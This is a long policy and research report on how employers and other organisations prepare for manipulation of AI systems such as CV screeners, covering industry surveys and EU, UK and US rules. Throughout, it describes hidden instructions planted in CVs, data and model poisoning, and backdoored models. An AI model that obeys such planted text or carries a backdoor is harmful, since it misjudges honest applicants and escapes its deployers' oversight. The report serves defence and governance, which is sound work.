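Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with AI agents. If the employer finds a hidden instruction that worked, it should first cut off the screener's access to other systems and preserve the logs. It can then search every stored CV for similar text and rescore the affected applicants. It should also reconsider the honest applicants who narrowly missed an interview, since one of them may have lost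 a place to the manipulated CV.

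## What do organisations know about the risk, and what do they do about it?

Some of these safeguards cost very little, but an organisation will use them only if someone there knows about the risk and has the time and authority to act on it. Awareness and practice can each exist without the other. A manager may call AI security important but have no plan for it. A company may have a useful safeguard that nobody introduced with attackers in mind, such as a recruiter who rereads the highest-scoring CVs.

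### Interviews and surveys from 2020 to 2023

In one of the earliest studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten were in cybersecurity and 18 had more than 1,000 employees, so this group was probably better prepared than most. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only 5 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

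Nearly all the organisations valued security, but of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems and said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that did not answer the question properly.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most academic work at the time. The researchers suspected that respondents were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting abuse within a day. If so, that one case had influenced organisations' fears more than any assessment of their own systems had.

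Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at what people understood in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewing 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. (Two large multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments.) Each participant described a machine learning project, drew its parts and marked where an attacker might interfere.

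Many participants mixed up attacks on the model with ordinary break-ins. One thought that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud security to poison the training data, although the data came from users, who could upload something harmful. Another heard the word "backdoor" and thought of malicious software packages. People who misunderstand the attack may put all their effort into passwords and firewalls, which don't stop a customer from submitting bad data.

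Some organisations did more to protect their models than they realised. Eight of the 15 mentioned measures that make a model harder to attack, such as retraining it or having a person check the data, but they had often adopted these measures to improve the model's performance. A company that does not know a check also protects it from attacks may drop it to save money.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of an anonymous questionnaire sent to a larger group. Of the 139 responses, as many as 35 came from academics with no industry experience. While 82 per cent of respondents said they knew about machine learning, only 28.7 per cent said they knew about attacks on it. About 17 per cent thought their organisation was likely to suffer such an attack in the next 12 months.

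In the same survey, 24 respondents (17.3 per cent) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work, but only five described an attack on the model or its training data when asked for details. Two of the five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. Among the clearer cases, one respondent reported that "users spam to optimize their strategy for job search". Another said that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Most of the other answers described data breaches or conventional attacks, or were too vague to classify.

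The researchers counted how many of seven kinds of safeguard each respondent's organisation had. Respondents reported more safeguards if they had seen a circumvention, expected an attack, knew about adversarial machine learning or worked for an organisation with more experience of AI. The organisation's size made no clear difference. However, the list included general measures such as documentation and incident response, so an organisation could have many of these safeguards and still have a model that was easy to fool.

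*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on why people fail to act. The study recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork, with an advertisement that did not mention security. They worked on tasks such as sales forecasting, property valuation and speech recognition. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. So at least ten had heard of these attacks but had no defence against them.

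Participants who knew about the attacks did not always understand them. One, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, had heard of adversarial examples but wrongly believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use them, when an attacker could have used the public service. None of the 21 monitored their models for attacks, and only one had tested a model for this kind of weakness before release.

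None of these four studies used a random sample, and three were small, so their percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. Most of the participants also built their own predictive models, whereas an employer that buys a CV screener in 2026 may have no data scientists.

### The picture in 2025 and 2026

The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office have better figures on practice. Their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is based on a random sample of 2,112 businesses contacted between August and December 2025. It found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices or processes for managing AI's risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31 per cent had no plans to. The results for charities were similar.

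The 24 per cent could understate how many AI users were prepared, because businesses that were only considering AI may have had nothing to protect yet. But even if every business with security practices was already using AI, only about 35 per cent of users had them. Businesses with these practices made up about 7 per cent of all businesses (24 per cent of 31 per cent), while 21 per cent of all businesses had already adopted AI tools.

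The share prepared for manipulation is probably even lower, because the question covered all AI risks. A rule against pasting customer records into a public chatbot would count as preparation. In follow-up interviews, organisations that discussed AI talked mostly about keeping control of their data and about criminals using AI to write better phishing emails.

The main report breaks down AI adoption by business size, but not the share with AI security practices. Related figures suggest larger businesses are probably better prepared.

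| | All businesses | Medium (50 to 249 employees) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| Consider cyber security to a large extent when buying software | 22% | 54% | 69% |
| Have formally reviewed the cyber risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |

The gap between awareness and practice also exists in cyber security more generally. In the same survey, 72 per cent of businesses said cyber security was a high priority for senior management, but only 30 per cent had carried out a cyber security risk assessment in the past year. Businesses may be slow to secure AI partly because they are slow to deal with security of any kind.

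Larger organisations seem to have trouble too. In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and others in related fields, surveyed 681 of them in Europe. Of these, 59 per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21 per cent said it could do so within half an hour. Only 42 per cent were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or a regulator.

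People who answered "don't know" were describing their own knowledge, so the first result does not support ISACA's suggestion that most organisations might leave a compromised system running for more than half an hour. An auditor may not know how to switch off the CV screener, while the engineer who installed it could do so in a minute. It would still be worrying if nobody knew whom to call. ISACA's worldwide poll of more than 3,400 respondents gives a better measure of practice. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

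The European respondents were more positive about human oversight, with 40 per cent saying that people approve most AI actions before they happen. Their approval may offer less protection than it seems to, given how many dangerous requests people approved in the experiments described earlier.

A second release from the same poll, ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, reports that 82 per cent of organisations expressly permitted the use of AI but only 42 per cent had a formal, comprehensive policy on it, and that 26 per cent followed no framework for governing it. The headline figure of 35 per cent and the finding that 71 per cent of respondents think AI has made phishing harder to spot are less relevant here, because both concern criminals' use of AI, not manipulation of an organisation's own systems. ISACA sells training and qualifications in AI risk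 and promotes one of them in the release.

The newest academic study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students, but the two groups answered different questions, so it cannot show whether industry and academia see the risk differently. Among the professionals, concern about attacks was linked to education or work experience in security but not to a background in machine learning.

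The result is plausible, since people who build models learn to think about accuracy and security staff learn to think about attackers, but it is fragile. The link with security experience was statistically significant (p = 0.035) and the link with machine learning experience narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). With 12 people, one different answer could have reversed either result. Some of the paper's percentages are also impossible for a group that size, such as the 95 per cent who had worked with machine learning algorithms.

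The students attempted two puzzles, including one in which they tried to poison a bakery's chatbot so it would misclassify a cookie. Afterwards, more of them agreed that machine learning and security were connected. Exercises like this might raise awareness with few resources, although the researchers did not test whether anyone later built a safer system.

### Why organisations that know about the risk do not act

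Lack of training explains part of the gap. Mink and colleagues found that company security courses covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models, and that popular online machine learning courses also left these attacks out. Several participants had come across the subject by chance in a podcast or on social media. But at least ten of the 21 knew about the attacks and had done nothing, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

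Many organisations have also never noticed an attack. One of Bieringer's participants worked for a company that let users upload pictures, and did not worry about poisoning because the company had seen little sign of it. The link that Grosse and colleagues found between past incidents and safeguards supports this explanation, but the safeguards could also explain the incidents, since an organisation with better safeguards is more likely to notice an attack. A lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety at a company that does not monitor its models.

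News about other victims may not be enough to change what organisations do. In the UK interviews, organisations of all sizes mentioned recent large attacks, and some said the news had made cyber security a higher priority for them. Yet only 19 per cent of businesses trained their staff in cyber security, the same share as the year before.

Good evidence suggests that conventional threats are one reason organisations do little about the manipulation of AI systems. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that their organisation's biggest threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges, before naming any attacks, they counted 35 mentions of conventional security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. In the UK survey, 38 per cent of businesses had experienced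 phishing in the past year, while only 47 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

A business without such basic protection is probably right to start there. Doing so would also protect its AI systems, since many of the AI breaches that IBM recorded began with a badly configured cloud service or a compromised application. This explanation fits the cybersecurity organisations in Kumar's study less well, since they presumably had the basics in place.

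Unclear ownership came up repeatedly in Mink's interviews. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," said one participant. Others thought it was a job for the security team, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. A participant who worked in banking said the data scientists and the security team had never worked on a project together. Four of Bieringer's 15 participants also placed responsibility elsewhere, for example with the client or another team. In ISACA's European poll, 20 per cent of respondents did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

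Divided responsibility is a particular problem with poisoning because one team may collect the corrupted data, another may train the model on it, and a third may see the strange behaviour months later. Several of Mink's participants treated the data they received as safe without knowing how anyone had collected or checked it. There is therefore good evidence that ownership is unclear, but none of these studies compared organisations that had a named owner with those that did not, so they cannot show how much appointing one would help.

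Many buyers trust their suppliers. In the UK survey, 38 per cent of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. One medium-sized firm adopted a new customer database even after pointing out that it did not support two-factor authentication. Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts often assumed free machine learning software from companies such as Google and Facebook was already protected against attacks, and that one organisation that rented its AI expected the provider to make it robust.

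An employer can reasonably trust its supplier on the parts of a system that only the supplier can test, but only the employer can decide whether its CV screener needs permission to update the personnel database. The evidence for this explanation is strong for software in general and weaker for AI, because the UK survey had no separate question about buying AI.

The main complaint in 2020 was a lack of tools, although several free toolkits for testing models already existed and Kumar and colleagues listed some of them. Three years later, none of Mink's participants knew of a tool they could use. They wanted defences built into the software they already had, and found research papers hard to understand and harder to apply. The problem seems to have been more that busy people could not find tools that suited their work than that no tools existed.

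This explanation is probably weaker now that buyers can add a filter to a language model without doing any research. But a company that installs a filter can truthfully report that it has a safeguard, even if it would fail against an attacker who adapts.

Weak incentives may matter more. Thirteen of the 14 participants who completed Bieringer's questionnaire said performance was a goal for their company's AI, but only six said security was. Some of Mink's participants had no time to build defences, and one estimated that a proper effort would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Defences can also make a model less accurate. One participant said a bank would not accept this because accuracy affected how much money it made, but another thought customers would if an attack could ruin the whole project.

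The losses that businesses notice are also usually small. In the UK survey, the typical business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0, and only 5 per cent put it at £4,000 or more. These figures cover all cyber attacks, and businesses may overlook some of the costs, but they help explain why managers feel little pressure to spend.

Pressure from customers seems to have an effect. One of Mink's participants had taken security courses only because large clients wanted evidence that the company took data privacy seriously. Clients rarely asked about attacks on models, so nobody took courses on those. Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate for basic security, may show a similar pattern. Between the last two surveys, the share of large businesses that required it from suppliers rose from 10 to 26 per cent, and the share of small businesses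 that held it rose from 5 to 12 per cent. The survey does not show that one caused the other, but a small firm told interviewers it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it".

### When is it reasonable to spend little?

An organisation that does little about manipulation may have good reasons. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why they considered particular attacks irrelevant, and many gave sensible answers. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data. One respondent's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. Others doubted that anyone would gain enough from an attack to bother. In a later survey by some of the same researchers, few respondents said that outsiders could reach their training data, which supports the point about access.

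Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that organisations can manage the risk without more robust models, which are expensive to build with current methods. A retailer may have little reason to pay for specialised defences if its AI forecasts sales from the retailer's own records and a manager checks each large order.

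A rough calculation can help an organisation decide whether to pay for security testing. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and, as in the hireEZ data, 0.9 per cent of the CVs contain deliberately hidden text. If all 90 of those applicants got an undeserved interview, and each interview cost $300 in staff time, the employer would lose $27,000 a year. If the hidden text worked for only one in ten of them, the loss would be $2,700. Paying a specialist $30,000 a year to test the CV screener by attacking it would cost more than it could save.

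By contrast, at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated, searching for hidden text would cost the employer about $1 a year in computing, and someone would have to check roughly 100 flagged CVs. Even an employer with good reasons to reject an expensive defence may therefore have no good reason to reject this one. A much larger budget would make sense for the invoice-paying agent described earlier, where the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

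Such a decision is valid only while the system stays the same. The retailer's forecasting tool becomes a more attractive target if someone connects it to supplier emails and lets it place orders by itself. The organisation should record why it considers an attack unlikely, who could reach the system and what the system is allowed to do, and review these assumptions whenever the supplier or the permissions change.

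The calculation also includes only the employer's own losses. If a manipulated CV takes the last interview place, the employer may lose $300 and an honest applicant may miss out on a job. The employer has no financial reason to budget for the applicant's loss unless the applicant, a customer or a regulator can make it do so.

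## What security duties do laws and standards place on deployers?

In the EU, the AI Act will place most of the duty to resist manipulation on the provider, which in the CV case is the screening firm. The employer, as the deployer, will have to follow the firm's instructions, supervise the system and report serious problems. Both sets of duties apply from December 2027. For now, the employer's binding duties come mainly from data protection and general cyber security law, which rarely mentions AI. The documents that cover attacks on AI in most detail are voluntary.

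### What Article 15 of the AI Act covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as the CV screener. A provider must design its system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text.

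The article then lists weaknesses specific to AI that the provider's technical measures have to address.

| Listed in Article 15 | Example in the CV case |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A customer slips false hiring records into the data the service learns from |
| Model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) | The screening firm downloads a model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant alters a CV so that the model misjudges it |
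| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts another applicant's details |
| Model flaws | Unclear, because the Act does not define the term |

Article 15's list of attacks does not include prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV probably counts as an adversarial example, which the article describes as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The applicant is probably also an unauthorised third party, because the employer authorised them to send a CV, not to give the model instructions. A provider might object that the employer invited the application. Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone, so no court has ruled on the point.

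The wording gives providers a lot of discretion. Their security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and must address the listed attacks only "where appropriate". A firm that never trains a model on customers' records could reasonably decide that it needs no defence against customers who submit false records. The plain-language summary at the top of the Commission's page omits "where appropriate", so a manager who reads only the summary may expect more protection than the law requires.

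Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 is more useful to a buyer worried about manipulation because it requires the instructions to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect.

### How much protection is "appropriate"?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines Article 15 phrase by phrase and finds many of its terms unclear. One difficulty is that engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental faults and deliberate attacks, while the Act uses it only for resistance to accidental errors and faults and treats resistance to attacks as cybersecurity. What engineers call adversarial robustness therefore falls under the Act's cybersecurity rules, and a supplier could truthfully say that its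 service meets the Act's robustness requirement without having tested it against attacks.

The Act also seems to set a lower standard for attacks than for errors, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own faults than over an attacker's actions. They do not think the law demands complete protection, since nobody can foresee every attack. On their reading, a provider must consider the system's purpose and what the generally acknowledged state of the art can achieve, and then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

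The Act gives no figure for that level, so it is unclear whether a screening service that attackers fool 1 per cent of the time is secure enough. The reference to the state of the art may help buyers, because if leading models resist attacks far better than the cheap model inside a service, the screening firm may have to explain why the cheap one was appropriate.

Nolte and colleagues point out that how robust a model looks can also depend on how its accuracy is measured. Engineers often test robustness by comparing a system's accuracy on ordinary inputs with its accuracy on altered ones. Suppose a firm's screener judges 95 per cent of 1,000 CVs correctly. The firm then adds hidden text to 100 of the CVs, and the screener gets 60 more of those wrong. Accuracy across all 1,000 falls only from 95 to 89 per cent, but accuracy on the 100 altered CVs falls from 95 to 35 per cent. The Act does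 not specify which measure to use.

The article also distinguishes "system vulnerabilities" from "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose a test: imagine replacing the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it was specific to AI. By this test, a hidden instruction in a CV exploits an AI-specific weakness, because a program that counts keywords would ignore it, but hidden keywords do not, because they would fool that program too. Zhang and colleagues found hidden keywords far more often than hidden instructions, so the list of AI-specific measures might not cover the most common trick, although the general duty to resist attacks still would.

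The cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions, while other EU security laws also require organisational measures, such as training and clear responsibilities. Nolte and colleagues think the omission matters less because Article 26 requires deployers to take organisational measures.

### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. The employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the provider's instructions, but the duties do not include testing the system for manipulation. The employer would break the law by switching off a hidden-text check that the instructions say to keep on. If the instructions never mention hidden text, Article 26 gives the employer little reason to look for it.

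The employer must assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Better evidence would be a record of who reviews the scores, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, who handles the problem next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even with such a record, a reviewer may approve bad results, as the experiments on approval prompts showed.

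The employer must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls the data. Applicants control what is in their CVs, so this rule probably does not require the employer to search them for hidden text.

Article 26 has three levels of monitoring and reporting:

- The employer must monitor the system as the instructions direct and pass relevant information to the provider.
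- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One undeserved interview is unlikely to qualify, but a backdoor that made the screener reject women might well do so.

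The employer must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. These logs might not help an investigator much, because the screening firm may hold the relevant ones, or they may record the score without the text that the model read. A backdoor could also sit unused for years, and by then the logs may be gone. According to IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI system in question or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

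Finally, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system on them. If it uses one on its own staff, for example when considering promotions, it must first inform them and their representatives. Anyone thinking of hiding text in a CV will also know from the notice to applicants that a machine will read it.

### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer can take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, without meaning to. Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, describes three ways this can happen. One is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a large recruitment agency might do with a screening service it resells to clients. Another is to make a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Training the screener further on the employer's own hiring records might count as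 one if the provider had not planned for it.

The third way is to change the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank every application. The chatbot's developer may never have intended it for recruitment, so the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system whose workings it cannot see. It is less clear whether one recruiter pasting in a few CVs would have the same effect.

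In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to set out what help the original provider owes in such cases. The provider must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid these obligations by adding a sentence to its terms, and the employer would then have all the provider's duties without a right to this help.

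The amended Article 25 also requires the screening firm and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply. The amendment adds AI models to the supplies this covers. Companies that break these rules can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The same maximum applies to deployers that break Article 26.

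The employer is not a party to that agreement and may never see it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. A single screening service might combine one company's model with another's text extraction and a third's filter, each supplied under its own written agreement.

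### The new dates, and an exemption for older systems

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules for CV screeners and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline. The delay covers the deployer's duties as well as the provider's, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

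Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date, so an employer that signs up in 2028 could still get an exempt service. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

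It is unclear how this exemption will apply to a service that replaces its language model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant change, few screening services will stay exempt for long. If it does not, an exempt service could become much easier to manipulate without ever coming under Article 15. The exemption also gives a screening firm a reason not to redesign an insecure product, because the redesigned product would be subject to the full set of rules.

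Article 4 of the Act already applies to employers, having required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. The July amendment weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support its development. The adopted text still places the duty on companies also, although Cooley describes it as shifting towards the Commission and member states. This employer could sensibly comply by teaching recruiters what hidden text is and how to report it.

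### The draft cybersecurity standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements engineers can test. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by 30 April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but it may comply in another way.

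The standard most relevant to manipulation, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is still a draft. It went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The Commission would then still have to cite it, as it did for another AI Act standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If prEN 18282 is published on time, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it before the rules start. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are written.

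The draft is much more specific than the Act. For each of the five items in Article 15, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also has a clause on threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes corrupting data that a system retrieves while in use, so tampering with the employer's store of job descriptions would count. It defines a model flaw as an exploitable weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, which addresses one of Nolte and colleagues' complaints.

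Its testing clauses cover poisoning, adversarial attacks, red-teaming, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and when a result is acceptable. The assumptions about the attacker could be the most valuable part, because many defences have failed against adaptive attacks.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no measures can eliminate every risk. If a provider cannot reasonably use a particular technique, it may choose an alternative and justify this in its technical documentation. A service could therefore meet the standard and still be easier to manipulate than a competing service, so a buyer may learn more from the justifications than from the claim of compliance.

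### ETSI's standard and the UK code

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is finished, and unlike prEN 18282 it sets duties for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It does not carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. Both the standard and the UK code on which ETSI based it are voluntary for companies. In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, but a "shall" applies only to an organisation that has decided, or agreed in a contract, to follow the document.

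The employer is a system operator under both documents. If the service uses the employer's hiring records, the employer is also a data custodian, meaning an organisation that controls who may use data and keeps it accurate. The table lists all 13 principles, who ETSI says is mainly responsible for each, and an example of what each involves.

| Principle | Mainly for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness | Operators, developers, data custodians | Staff security training shall cover AI |
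| 2. Design for security | Operators, developers | The system shall have only the permissions it needs |
| 3. Evaluate threats | Developers, operators | Both shall analyse threats, again whenever a setting changes |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | If human oversight is a safeguard, technical measures shall support it |
| 5. Track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | Operators shall plan for recovery from attacks on AI |
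| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | Both shall create and test an incident plan |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | Operators shall justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | Developers shall release hashes of model components they share |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Operators shall test before deployment, with developers' support |
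| 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Not specified | Operators shall explain limitations and likely failures to users |
| 11. Maintain updates | Developers, operators | Developers should retest after a major update |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Operators shall log system and user actions |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | Both shall securely delete data when they retire a system |

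An employer that followed all this would do much more than Article 26 requires. In particular, it would test the screener before using it, and ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

Several provisions deal with poisoning. Threat analysis should consider it. Developers that offer online access to a model have to limit attacks through that access, for example by restricting how fast anyone can submit data. Developers, operators and data custodians have to check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Operators should look for signs of poisoning in their logs. These provisions would help a screening firm that trains on recruiters' ratings.

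Prompt injection gets less attention. ETSI and the UK government both mention indirect prompt injection in their introductions, but the term does not appear in ETSI's 13 principles. The examples for threat analysis are data poisoning and two privacy attacks, so an employer that used only those examples might overlook the hidden line in a CV. Other provisions, such as the one on minimum permissions, do apply to prompt injection, and ETSI defines an adversarial attack broadly enough to include any specially crafted input.

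Under the second principle, developers and operators have to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can promise this for a language model that reads strangers' CVs. The third principle more realistically acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. An employer would do better to treat the second principle as a goal and record the remaining risk.

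Applicants barely appear in either document. They do not use the screener, so they are not end-users. The remaining category, "affected entities", covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Read literally, this excludes an applicant whom the screener rejects. The wording is presumably a drafting error, but it matters because the category determines whom organisations should support after a security incident.

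### Duties that already apply

CVs contain personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to CV screening since 2018. Article 32 requires the employer and the screening firm to take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. These include, as appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The GDPR therefore already gives the employer a legal reason to test its security, which Article 26 of the AI Act will not do.

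How far this covers manipulation depends on what the attacker achieves. If a hidden instruction makes the screener send out other applicants' files, that is clearly a personal data breach. The employer must report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the instruction only gets its author an undeserved score, no data has leaked and nobody has tampered with a stored record. The score is still inaccurate personal data, and the GDPR requires accuracy, but Article 32 is less certain to apply.

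Employers in some sectors have further duties. NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, covers fields such as energy, transport, health and digital services, and mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 employees. Covered organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to turn the directive into national law, and many were late. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and control the risks from technology suppliers. Neither law was written with prompt injection in mind, but a hospital or bank cannot exclude its CV screener from its risk management just because the system uses AI.

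The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. Since September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other rules apply from December 2027. The first standard to support the law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A high-risk AI system that meets this law's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The law probably covers a screening program that the employer installs, but not a screening service that runs entirely on a website.

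UK law has close equivalents. The UK GDPR contains the same security duty as Article 32, and regulations from 2018 cover operators of essential services. Another law sets minimum security rules for connected consumer products, such as a ban on easily guessed default passwords. Financial regulators require banks and insurers to keep their most important services running through disruption, which would cover a payment system but probably not recruitment. The UK has no general AI law like the AI Act, so UK employers have no domestic duties equivalent to those in Article 26, although the EU rules can apply to them if they use an AI system's results in the EU.

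### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that sets security requirements for the AI systems companies buy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against companies with poor data security. Some states, including New York, require reasonable safeguards for certain kinds of personal data. Like European laws, these laws cover leaked files more clearly than manipulated scores.

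Guidance from federal agencies is more specific. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays for AI, each a selection of controls from the catalogue adapted to a particular use. The proposed uses include generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. A CV screener could need two overlays, because it uses a generative model for a predictive task. The overlays are voluntary for private companies, as are CISA's joint guidance on agents and the US agencies' ten practices for agent incidents.

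Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services gave banks and insurers guidance on how its binding cyber security regulation applied to AI, and said it was adding no new requirements. The guidance dealt mainly with data theft and with criminals who use AI as a tool. Federal bank supervisors have long expected banks to get independent checks of their models, including those they buy. A bank could extend these checks to manipulation, but supervisors developed them mainly to catch errors and misuse of models.

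### The employer's duties

The table applies these rules to an employer in the EU that buys a CV-screening service and does not become its provider.

| Duty | Source | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure applicants' data and test the safeguards | GDPR, Article 32 | Yes | Since May 2018 |
| Report personal data breaches within 72 hours | GDPR, Article 33 | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Since May 2018 |
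| Support staff's AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | Yes | Since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Manage cyber risks, including suppliers | NIS2 or DORA | Only in the sectors they cover | NIS2: national laws due October 2024. DORA: since January 2025 |
| Follow instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs, inform applicants | AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, unless the system is exempt | From 2 December 2027 |
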